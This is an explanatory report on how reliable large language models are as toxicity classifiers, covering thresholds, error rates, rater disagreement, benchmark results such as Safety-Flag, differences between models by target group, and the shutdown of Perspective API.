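# How reliable large language models are as toxicity classifiers when versions, prompts and inputs change

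## What an LLM toxicity classifier does and how its verdicts can vary

Toxicity classification is the task of deciding whether a piece of text is toxic, hateful or otherwise harmful. News sites and forums classify readers' comments to decide which to hide or send to a moderator. Companies that run chatbots classify what users type and what the chatbot answers, and social scientists use the same tools to measure how hostile online discussion is. For years most of these tools were small models trained only for this task, but a growing share are now large language models (LLMs), general programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict which piece of text comes next. An LLM toxicity classifier is either a general LLM given written instructions for the task or an LLM specially trained for it.

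"Toxic" has no single agreed meaning. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, runs Perspective API, long the standard tool in the field (an API is a service that other programs call over the internet). Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make someone leave the conversation. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide lists hate and harassment as separate categories, and classes hateful remarks about chess players as harassment because chess players are not a protected group. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, note that the same expression may therefore get different decisions under different rules. A verdict only makes sense relative to a policy, the written rules that define a violation.

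Scoring a classifier also requires reference labels, which are human judgments treated as the correct answers. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) used 1.25 million news comments rated by crowd workers, usually four per comment. It counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic or very toxic, so a two-two split counted as toxic.

### One decision, step by step

The operator (whoever runs the classifier) puts a comment, such as "I recommend you also read this awesome article" from Yue's paper, into a prompt, the text the LLM receives. The prompt also contains the policy, or at least a question such as whether the comment is toxic, and specifies the form of the answer. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a benchmark for LLM moderators, presents each decision as a multiple-choice question in which A means flagging the text and B means leaving it alone.

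An LLM works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for each position in its answer it computes a probability for every token it knows. Suppose that at the point where the answer belongs, A gets a probability of 0.62, B gets 0.31, and the remaining 0.07 is spread over tokens that answer nothing. Hu drops the remainder and rescales:

flag probability = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) = 0.62 / 0.93 ≈ 0.67

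Confidence measures how sure the classifier is of its verdict, whether it flags a comment or passes it. Hu takes the larger of the flag probability and its complement, so this comment has a confidence of 0.67, while a comment with a flag probability of 0.10 passes with a confidence of 0.90. Hu also had each model rate its confidence from 1 to 10 as part of its answer. This rating can differ from the confidence computed from token probabilities.

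Turning token probabilities into a verdict also involves small choices, such as which tokens to count. A model may put part of its probability on "Yes" and part on "yes" or on a variant with a space in front. *Granite Guardian* (2024), which presents a model that answers Yes for risky text and No for safe text, therefore adds up the probabilities of all the top-ranked tokens that contain each word. The usual method reads only one token for each answer.

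A threshold then turns the flag probability into a verdict. With a threshold of 0.5 the operator flags the example comment, and with 0.7 the comment passes. If the operator lets the LLM write out the more probable of two answers, the threshold is 0.5 even if nobody chose it, and that can be a bad choice. When Yue had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, label the news comments and flagged everything above 0.5, the model flagged 57.0% of them, while the crowd had called 7.6% toxic. Yue also ran the comparison with only the highest-scoring comments flagged, as many as the crowd had called toxic, which changes the verdict on about half the corpus with the same model and prompt.

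Finally, the verdict triggers an action, and one score may trigger several. The Perspective plugin for the forum software Discourse can ask authors whether they want to submit a post and can flag posts for moderators. Its instructions suggest thresholds of about 0.85 for the warning and 0.9 for the flag. With a flag threshold of 0.9, a small shift in score from 0.89 to 0.91 is enough to get a post flagged. OpenAI's guide advises developers to treat moderation scores as signals for their own policy rather than as an automatic decision to block.

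### Four kinds of system

To build an older type of toxicity classifier, developers collect many texts, have people label them, and train a model to reproduce the labels. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the current generation of Perspective, a single multilingual model that reads text character by character. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a classifier of this type is not given the written policy and has to infer the rules from the labelled examples, so a change of policy means retraining. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Google staff, reports that these classifiers also tend to miss sarcasm, cultural context and coded language. However, they are cheap and quick to run, and OpenAI acknowledges that one trained on tens of thousands of good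 examples can still outperform its own policy-reading model.

A prompted general model needs no training data from the operator, who writes the policy into the prompt as ordinary text and changes the rules by editing it. The model takes more computing power and time than a smaller one, so Kath and colleagues describe platforms that use small models for most posts and reserve the LLM for the ambiguous ones.

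Guard models lie between the two. Developers train these language models specifically to label text as safe or unsafe, but the models still take a policy in the prompt. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built an early and influential one, Llama Guard, at Meta. They collected 13,997 labelled user prompts and chatbot responses, sorted them into six categories of harm plus a safe class, and used three quarters of them to train a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters. The prompt lists the categories, and the model answers "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token, then lists any violated categories on a new line. The score is the probability of that first token. To make the model follow the list it receives, the team sometimes deleted the violated categories from a training prompt and changed the correct answer to "safe". OpenAI's more recent gpt-oss-safeguard reads any policy the developer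 supplies and writes out its reasoning before the verdict, which makes it slow and costly to run on everything a platform receives.

A moderation endpoint is a hosted service that takes a text and returns harm categories and scores. OpenAI's endpoint returns an overall flag, plus a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. Its model is based on GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, but the operator writes no prompt and cannot change the categories. The boundaries between these kinds of classifier are loose. Perspective is also a hosted service that returns scores, but it uses a smaller, purpose-trained model. Mazzoni and Failla tested another design, models that accept written rules as an LLM does but return only a choice, a probability or a score.

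Downloaded and hosted models differ in how much an operator who is accountable for the verdicts can inspect and keep unchanged. An operator who has downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can keep the same model indefinitely. The nearest equivalent for a hosted model is a model snapshot, a fixed, dated version that users can call until the provider withdraws it.

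| Kind of system | Weights | Version | Policy and prompt | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older trained classifier | Private for Perspective; open for some others | Jigsaw decides for Perspective; the operator decides for downloaded models | No prompt; the policy is implicit in the training labels | A score for each attribute |
| Prompted general model | Open or private, depending on the model | Fixed after download; otherwise a snapshot, if the provider offers one | The operator writes everything | Full access after download; often unavailable from hosted reasoning models |
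| Guard model | Often open | Fixed after download | The operator supplies the policy, usually in a set format | Available from the answer tokens after download |
| Moderation endpoint | Private | The provider's current model or a dated one | The provider sets the categories | A score for each category |

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a dated version of its moderation model as available through the API. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) therefore slightly overstate their objection in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that OpenAI offers the endpoint only as "omni-moderation-latest", a name under which the model may change. Still, the code examples in OpenAI's guide all use the "latest" name, so operators who copy them accept future changes by default. OpenAI warns in the guide that it plans to keep upgrading the model and that rules built on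 its scores may need recalibration as a result.

The other entry concerns token probabilities, which hosted models increasingly do not return. Hu could record only a verdict and a stated confidence from GPT-5.4-mini, a reasoning model (one that works through intermediate text before it answers). In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that several GPT-5 models do not return token probabilities either, although GPT-5.1 did return some. A 2025 Anthropic documentation page lists the request for token probabilities among the fields that the company's OpenAI-compatible interface ignores. Without these probabilities, the operator has no threshold to adjust, but can reword the prompt or, as Yue did with two of Anthropic's Claude models, ask for a rating from 0 to 100 and choose a cut-off on that scale.

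### The closure of Perspective API

These differences have become pressing because Perspective is about to shut down. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and made it free. Hartmann and colleagues report that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that the New York Times and Vox Media used it in their comment systems. They also found 241 research papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that used it to grade the output of language models and another 29 that used it to filter the models' training text.

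Jigsaw will end the service on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It took requests for new usage and larger quotas only until February 2026, and it offers no help with migration. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen.

Many users are turning to LLMs. Replies to the closure notice on the plugin's page point forum owners to Discourse's LLM-based tools, which Discourse customers already use for this purpose. Yue expects the next measurements of online toxicity to come from LLMs as well. Hartmann and colleagues would prefer researchers to move to open-weight models with clear version numbers rather than to another closed endpoint. They also observe that people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked model versions.

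A threshold chosen for one toxicity classifier can't be carried over to another. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a collection that was half toxic and half not, and Hartmann and colleagues found researchers using thresholds such as 0.7, often without reporting them. A score of 0.9 from Perspective, a flag probability of 0.9 from Qwen and a hate score of 0.9 from OpenAI's endpoint are different quantities, so a forum that changes tools but keeps its threshold is in effect choosing a new one at random.

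### Counting the errors

An operator comparing an old tool with its replacement needs to know how many errors each one makes. The table below uses 10,000 hypothetical comments, with the same share of toxic comments as Yue's news comments and round error rates well inside the range Hu measured across models.

| | Toxic | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 570 | 924 | 1,494 |
| Not flagged | 190 | 8,316 | 8,506 |
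| Total | 760 | 9,240 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all texts that are harmful, here 760 of 10,000, or 7.6%. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable texts that the classifier flags, 924 of 9,240, or 10%. The miss rate is the share of harmful texts that it does not flag, 190 of 760, or 25%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, 570 of 1,494, or 38%, so a moderator reviewing the flagged texts would find about six in ten acceptable.

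Precision depends heavily on prevalence. Hu's benchmark is half harmful and half benign so that a model cannot score well by flagging everything. On such a test, the same two error rates would give a precision of 88%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, also misleads, because a program that never flagged anything would score 92%, higher than the 89% in the table.

Moving the threshold trades false alarms against misses. Raising it never increases the false-alarm rate or reduces the miss rate.

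### The same text, a different verdict

None of these rates measures whether a classifier gives the same answer twice. If the classifier in the table were updated and still made 1,114 errors, with the same number of each type, every rate would stay the same. But if the new errors all fell on different comments from the old ones, the update would have changed 2,228 verdicts. A flip is a change of verdict on the same text after something other than the text has changed. Average accuracy would not reveal these flips, though the people who wrote the comments would notice them.

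In Yue's data, a second round of labelling on about 60,000 comments changed 2.4% of the verdicts of Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, or roughly 1,450 verdicts. Yue was measuring how much toxicity rises with each further level of replies, and that figure moved by only 0.02 percentage points. This is close to perfect repeatability for a study of averages, but the changes matter more to the people whose comments received a different verdict.

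A classifier can also be consistent and wrong. Haiku labels the comment about the awesome article toxic but passes the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". It could give the same two verdicts every time and still be wrong about one of them. A change of verdict can also be correct. If a forum bans reading recommendations, the comment about the article should start to fail. A change counts against reliability only when the meaning of the text and the substance of the policy have stayed the same.

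The verdict on the example comment can change for five reasons. A different model may classify it differently. In Hu's tests, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign texts, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10%. A different prompt may also change the verdict, for instance one that asks for a rating from 0 to 100 instead of offering four answers from "very toxic" to "not toxic". Repeating a run with the same model and prompt can flip the verdict, as happened with some of Haiku's, although Hu found almost no such variation in open models set to always give their most probable answer. The provider may update the model without renaming the service, as Jigsaw did when it retrained Perspective without announcing every update. Finally, the writer may disguise words, typing "y0u" and "awes0me", which readers still understand but the model receives as different tokens.

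## Measuring false alarms and misses

A classifier's error rates depend on the texts it receives and the policy it applies. Published figures help an operator narrow the choice of models, but they come from other texts and policies, so the operator has to measure the rates on its own service. This requires a test set, which is a sample of texts that each have a reference label.

### Building the test set

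The sample should come from the texts the classifier will moderate. The simplest method is to draw them at random, but most will be acceptable. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues sampled 540,000 tweets from all those posted publicly during 24 hours in September 2022, and three trained native speakers labelled each one. Under Twitter's own definition, 0.29% of tweets were hateful on average across eight languages. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 texts would contain about 29 hateful ones.

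This is a problem because the miss rate comes from the harmful texts alone. Suppose an operator labels 1,000 news comments, 76 of them turn out to be toxic, and the classifier misses 19 of those, or 25%. The 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n)

where n is the number of texts behind the rate. With n = 76 the margin is about 10 percentage points, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 35%. A false-alarm rate of 10% on the other 924 comments has a margin of only 2 points.

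The operator can get more harmful texts for the same labelling effort by including extra texts that an existing classifier scored high, then weighting the results back to the shares found in ordinary traffic. The sample still needs texts with low scores, because people who label only what the classifier flagged can measure its precision but can't find the harmful texts it missed.

Several people should label each text independently. A well-known collection labeled this way comes from Civil Comments, a commenting platform for about 50 English-language news sites. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), a study of rating scales, took its test comments from that collection.

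Up to ten people rated each of the 1.8 million comments in that collection as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic. The published score is the share of raters who chose one of the two toxic answers, so users of the data can set their own cut-off.

The operator also needs a rule for turning votes into a reference label, and should choose it before looking at the classifier's results. One such rule is to leave out disputed texts. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026), a case study on hate speech, dropped 132 of 1,000 texts from its main reference set because the two lay raters disagreed about them. *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025) kept only the sentences on which all raters agreed. The remaining labels are more trustworthy, but a classifier in use has to handle disputed texts too, so its score on such a test set will probably be too good.

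Labels written for another purpose also need a conversion rule. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, merged ten datasets into one with the labels "safe" and "unsafe". They counted protest tweets in the category "force" as unsafe, including one reporting that tear gas had been fired while a crowd called for peace. Llama Guard passed that tweet, which counted as a miss, while OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged it. On the merged data, the team's own model, SafePhi, had a macro-F1 score of 0.89, against 0.77 for OpenAI's endpoint and 0.74 for Llama Guard. (Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each class and averages the two classes.) SafePhi was trained on another part of the same data, so some of its lead may come from learning these conversion rules.

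### Disagreement between raters

Simple percentages make raters look more consistent than they are when most texts are acceptable. Suppose two people rate 100 comments. Both call the same 5 toxic, each calls 3 others toxic that the other person accepts, and both accept the remaining 89. They agree on 94 comments. But each of them calls 8% of the comments toxic, so if they had handed out those labels at random they would still have agreed on 0.08 × 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.92 = 85.3% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

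kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) ≈ 0.59

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The voting rule greatly affects prevalence, which is 5% if a toxic label requires both votes and 11% if one vote is enough.

Kappas in this range are common. Three senior researchers rated 50 sentences for *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection*, and their pairwise kappas were 0.74, 0.52 and 0.34. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which expert moderators on a popular Reddit forum reached 0.46 on a related measure. It also cites a study in which giving raters a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement.

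Some disagreements between raters are mistakes, and others arise because people draw the line in different places. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxicity in context, separates annotation errors from cases where different answers are both correct. In HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts, three raters labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal and marked the words that justified their choice. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked at posts on which the raters split between hateful and offensive. In 73% of the pairs of raters who chose different labels, both had marked substantially overlapping words.

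The choice of raters also affects the labels. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, a survey of 17,280 people, found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic. The measured error rates may therefore change if an operator recruits a different panel for the next test, even if the classifier stays the same.

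Reference labels can also be plainly wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) examines a guard model's remaining errors on public benchmarks and concludes that most of the apparent misses were mislabelled items. The model's developers wrote the paper and have an interest in that conclusion, but any operator can do the same check by having people reread a sample of the errors.

### The highest score a classifier can reach

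When raters disagree about a post, even a classifier that always predicts the majority label will contradict at least one of them. Three raters labeled each post in HateXplain's training set, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the posts. The classifier would match all three votes on the other 51.3% and at most two of the three on the split posts, so it would match at most 0.513 + 0.487 × 2/3 ≈ 84% of the individual votes.

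Gordon and colleagues made a more careful calculation for a large set of Jigsaw's comments. Some people had rated the same comment more than once, so the team could estimate how often raters contradict themselves and remove that inconsistency from the votes. They then scored an imaginary classifier that always returned the majority label. Against the raters' stable individual opinions, its precision was 77% and its recall was 49%, meaning it missed about half of the individual judgments that a comment was toxic. Its miss rate against the majority labels was zero.

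A classifier can agree with the reference labels more closely than two people agree with each other. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) shows this for essay grades, where a model can agree with the average of two raters more closely than the raters agree with each other, because averaging removes some of the noise. A toxicity classifier that exceeds human agreement in this way has therefore not necessarily shown better judgment than a person.

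Majority labels remain noisy in close cases. If 60% of all suitable raters would call a comment toxic, most of a three-person panel will call it toxic only 65% of the time, and most of an eleven-person panel about 75% of the time. With panels of three, a classifier that always agreed with the majority of all suitable raters would be marked wrong on such a comment about one time in three.

These effects are a good reason to keep each annotator's vote. Muhumuza and colleagues trained three small classifiers on HateXplain, each about 69% accurate overall. Accuracy was 80% to 83% on posts where annotators were unanimous and 55% to 58% on posts where they disagreed. The models were much smaller than today's LLMs, but an operator who has kept the votes can split any classifier's results the same way. Errors on unanimous texts suggest a fault in the classifier, while many errors on disputed texts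 may mean the policy needs to be clearer.

With a fixed labelling budget, rating more texts means having fewer raters per text. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated this trade-off using the patterns in five sets of human ratings. They made one simulated model worse than another by a known amount and checked which combinations of texts and raters revealed the difference. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, report that more texts help most when the measure is agreement with the majority, while more raters, often over ten per text, help when the range of opinion matters. With the right balance, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough to tell two models apart. However, about half the votes in the toxicity data behind the simulation were for "toxic". On a forum where 5% of comments are toxic, measuring a classifier's miss rate closely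 will take far more ratings.

### Error rates in Safety-Flag

Safety-Flag, which Hu published in September 2026, can be used to compare many models on the same texts. It turns seven existing benchmarks into about 1,400 decisions on whether to flag a text, with 198 to 200 items from each benchmark and roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign ones. ToxiGen supplies statements about social groups, and ToxiChat supplies offensive and inoffensive dialogue. BeaverTails, Aegis and WildGuard cover wider kinds of harm in exchanges with chatbots. XSTest mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. In Ethics, the model judges whether an action is immoral.

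Hu converted each benchmark's own labels by fixed rules. For ToxiGen, human toxicity scores of 4 and 5 became "flag", 1 and 2 became "do not flag", and items scored 3 were left out, which removes some of the hardest cases. Hu checked the conversion for the other six benchmarks by having two LLMs relabel 150 items. The LLMs agreed with the converted labels at kappas of 0.89 and 0.87. Agreement was weakest on the Aegis items, at 0.68 and 0.61, although the two LLMs agreed with each other there at 0.91.

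The test covered six open-weight general models, four guard models and three models for reference. The guard models were not scored on Ethics because moral judgments are outside their purpose. Their rates, and the average for general models in the last row, therefore come from six benchmarks.

| Model | Kind | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | General | 18.6% | 8.7% |
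| Gemma-2-9B | General | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| Mistral-7B | General | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | General | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | Reference | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | Reference | 5.7% | 24.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reference | 16.5% | 20.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | Guard | 13.1% | 10.9% |
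| ShieldGemma 9B | Guard | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Aegis 7B | Guard | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| Average of the six general models | General | 32.9% | 18.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign items overall, and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones. Each model made the same kind of error on the benchmarks closest to ordinary toxicity. On ToxiGen, Llama flagged 94% of the benign statements and OLMo missed 72% of the toxic ones. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason before answering, had a far lower false-alarm rate than the original, so a model's family is a poor predictor of its errors.

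Accuracy doesn't show these differences. Qwen2.5-32B and gpt-5.4-mini were both right on about 86% of items, but Qwen made about twice as many false alarms and gpt-5.4-mini about twice as many misses. A model can also estimate prevalence accurately while misclassifying many items. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the model Zephyr missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the others, but these errors cancelled out, so it labelled 43.0% of tweets hateful, which was the true share.

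A low miss rate alone doesn't show that a classifier is reliable either. Mazzoni and Failla tested a model called Laya on sentences labelled under Facebook's hate-speech policy. When given all the policy labels, Laya caught every violating sentence but also flagged most of the acceptable ones, so only 59% of its decisions about whether a sentence broke the rules were correct.

### Guard models and general models

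All four guard models had lower false-alarm rates than the average general model. Llama-3.1-8B raises that average considerably, but even without it the average would be about 23%, higher than any guard model's rate. The guard models did not have this advantage over every general model. The false-alarm rate for gpt-4.1-mini was 5.7%, although that figure includes the Ethics items.

The guards' miss rates varied much more. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, and Hu notes that its policy covers only four types of harm. WildGuard and Aegis had the best balance of the four guards, but each was trained on data that overlaps with the benchmark of the same name. An operator considering a guard model should compare the harms it was trained on with the forum's policy, since a low false-alarm rate may partly reflect a narrow definition of harm.

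Newer guard models may do better. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that its smaller model has an average false-alarm rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5% on seven benchmarks of requests to chatbots. These benchmarks use different items from Hu's and test whether a request is safe to answer, not whether a comment is toxic.

The same reservation applies to much of Safety-Flag. Some of its items concern morality or dangerous requests, all are in English, and none tests a conversation over several turns. Most of the models have between seven and nine billion parameters and are well behind the best models of late 2026. The error rates also come from a single prompt, and some changed when Hu reversed the answer options. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how widely error rates can differ than of how a current model will perform on a particular forum.

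### From a balanced test to real traffic

Suppose a forum receives 10,000 comments, 5% of them harmful, and gpt-5.4-mini makes errors at the rates Hu measured. It would catch 403 of the 500 harmful comments and miss 97, and it would also flag about 920 of the 9,500 acceptable ones. Precision would be 403 / (403 + 920), or about 30%, so roughly seven in ten flagged comments would be acceptable.

On a balanced test the model's precision would be 89%, because the test would contain only one acceptable text for every harmful one, where the forum has 19. In general,

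precision = prevalence × (1 − miss rate) / [prevalence × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate]

At Twitter's prevalence of 0.29%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 2%. Small uncertainties in the error rates also matter more when prevalence is low. The false-alarm rate was measured on roughly 700 benign items, so it has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way, and precision on the forum could be anywhere from about 26% to 36%.

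This arithmetic assumes that the error rates stay the same outside the benchmark, and they may not. XSTest's harmless requests were written to provoke false alarms, so ordinary comments may cause fewer. But a benchmark may also underrepresent the difficult material in real traffic. Tonneau and colleagues found that many of the tweets with the highest hate scores contained profanity or aggression but did not attack a protected group. GPT-5.1 achieved high recall on their representative sample only with very low precision. For Perspective, no threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any of the eight languages.

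Prevalence also differs between types of harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) weighted chatbots' failure rates by how often each type of request appears in real conversations. Sexual content and violent or extremist content had similar refusal rates on the benchmark, but estimated exposure to sexual content was about ten times as high because users ask for it more often. A forum can apply the same weighting to its own categories, such as insults and threats, once it has measured how common each is.

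### Choosing a model by cost

An operator choosing between models has to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Hu combines that judgment with prevalence and the two error rates:

R = (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate + prevalence × cost ratio × miss rate

The cost ratio is the number of false alarms that one miss counts as. R is the average number of errors per text, with each miss weighted by the cost ratio. For gpt-5.4-mini at 5% prevalence and a cost ratio of 10, R = 0.95 × 0.097 + 0.05 × 10 × 0.194 ≈ 0.189, the equivalent of 189 false alarms per 1,000 texts. The table gives R for four of Hu's models and for flagging nothing.

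| Cost per 1,000 texts | 5% prevalence, ratio 1 | 5% prevalence, ratio 10 | 50% prevalence, ratio 1 | 50% prevalence, ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 120 | 364 | 320 | 2,754 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 181 | 220 | 137 | 528 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 262 | 296 | 174 | 511 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 102 | 189 | 146 | 1,019 |
| Flag nothing | 50 | 500 | 500 | 5,000 |

Which model has the lowest weighted error depends on how common harmful items are and how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm. At 5% prevalence, gpt-5.4-mini has the lowest weighted error of the four models, whether a miss counts the same as a false alarm or ten times as much. At 50% prevalence, Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest when the two errors count equally, and Gemma-2-9B does slightly better when a miss counts ten times as much. OLMo-2-7B misses more than half of the harmful items, but at 5% prevalence it still has a lower weighted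 error than Qwen as long as a miss counts for less than about 3.7 false alarms.

If 5% of comments are harmful and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, flagging nothing results in less total harm than using any of these models. On the example forum, gpt-5.4-mini flags about 2.3 acceptable comments for every harmful one it catches, so acting on its verdicts reduces total harm only if a miss is more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true of threats, but it is less likely to be true of mild rudeness. How bad a false alarm is also depends on the action taken, since hiding a comment harms its writer more than sending it to a moderator who approves it a minute later.

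The formula weights every miss equally and leaves out the price of running the model. It also treats each model's error rates as fixed, but an operator with access to scores can change them by moving the threshold. That operator should calculate R for each model at a range of thresholds, using error rates from the operator's own test set, and compare each model's lowest value. Otherwise a model may look worse only because its default threshold suits a different forum.

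## Comparing models and finding errors that averages hide

A forum-wide error rate averages over many kinds of comment. Two classifiers with the same false-alarm rate may flag different people's comments, and a classifier with a low overall rate may still flag a large share of the acceptable comments about one group or in one dialect. An operator can look for such errors by running several models on the same texts and comparing error rates between slices (subsets of the test texts that share a feature).

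### Seven systems and the same sentences

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave identical sentences to seven systems: the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral, four general LLMs (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3) and Perspective. They assembled the sentences from parts. Each hateful sentence starts with "all" or "some", followed by one of 125 groups and one of about 55 hostile phrases, such as "are criminals", and most end with a call for hostility or violence. The combinations produced 958,500 hateful sentences, and positive and neutral ones brought the total to over 1.3 million.

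Mistral's endpoint gave the hateful sentences a mean score of 0.943 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Perspective gave them 0.514. The other five systems fell in between. Averaged over the systems, sentences about sexual orientation scored 0.822 and those about race 0.786, against 0.557 for levels of education and 0.500 for interest groups such as animal rights activists. The phrases are the same for every group, so only the words that name the group can explain these differences. But some of those words are slurs, apparently including five of the eight terms for sexual orientation, which probably raises that category's average.

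Two groups with neutral names show how differently the systems rank targets.

| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |

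OpenAI's endpoint had the lowest score in the table for one group and the second highest for the other. Its hate category covers religion but not political outlook, so much of that gap may follow from its rules. The gap would still be a problem for a forum that wants to protect both groups equally.

The systems' scores also differed for slurs in friendly sentences, such as "All [slur] are great people." For anti-Black slurs in these sentences, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, depending on the slur, while those of OpenAI's endpoint ranged from 0.018 to 0.142. Claude's scores suit a policy that bans slurs outright, and OpenAI's suit one that bans only attacks. For positive sentences without slurs, most systems averaged below 0.02, but Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Mistral's endpoint scored praise of Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99. Fasching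 and Lelkes treat that as a false alarm, although many forums would want to remove such a comment.

The mean scores don't show how many sentences each system would flag, because the scales differ. The general LLMs rated severity from 1 to 10, with 5 for moderate hate speech, whereas Perspective scores toxicity. Fasching and Lelkes worked out from the endpoints' yes-or-no answers that Mistral flags a text above about 0.63 and OpenAI above about 0.40. If a text scored 0.5 on both, OpenAI would flag it and Mistral would not. Comparing groups within one system is safer because the scale stays the same, but even there the general LLMs did not apply a single threshold. Claude and GPT-4o flagged nearly every sentence that contained certain slurs, however low they rated it.

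Constructed sentences let researchers change the group and nothing else. But they leave out most of what makes moderation hard, such as coded language and conversational context, and they include combinations that few people would write, such as one-percenters taking "our" jobs. Each group appears in the same number of sentences, so the averages don't describe any forum's traffic. Newer systems have also overtaken all of those tested. Most importantly, no people rated the sentences, so the experiment measured disagreement between systems and can't show which of them was right. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that the two researchers are now comparing the systems' scores with human perceptions.

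### Errors by target group

With reference labels, the same method can measure errors. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used HateCheck, a published suite of short test sentences whose labels people have validated. In 421 of its templates, only the name of the target changes. The seven targets are women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Wang and Song tested four hosted LLMs in September 2026, and each had a balanced accuracy above 0.95. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful sentences caught and the share of acceptable ones passed.)

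For each group they then calculated

excess error = average over templates of (error on this group − average error on the other six groups)

where an error counts as 1 and a correct verdict as 0. If a classifier misses a template's sentence about women but catches the other six, that template contributes 1 to the women's average and −1/6 to each other group's. Because the wording and the correct label are the same across a template, a difference can't arise from some groups having harder sentences.

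Two of the models missed hateful sentences about women more often than those about other groups, Hy4 Preview by 8.3 percentage points and DeepSeek Flash by 4.4. Hy4 Preview missed "I really can't stand women like you" but flagged the same sentence about every other group. Because women are the target of one sentence in seven, the 8.3-point excess adds only about 1.2 points to the overall miss rate, which is easy to overlook.

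Each model also had to explain its verdict. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the sentence about women, it described that sentence as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual, yet it cited protected status for the same template filled in for at least one other group. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its verdict, so this pattern only suggests a cause. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not eliminate the gap.

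False-alarm rates also seemed to differ between groups, but most of the difference disappeared when Wang and Song compared only the shared templates. HateCheck includes sentences with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group have taken back for their own use, for only some groups. The models often flagged these sentences, which raised those groups' false-alarm rates. A gap between two slices can therefore come from the kinds of text they contain rather than from the feature that defines them.

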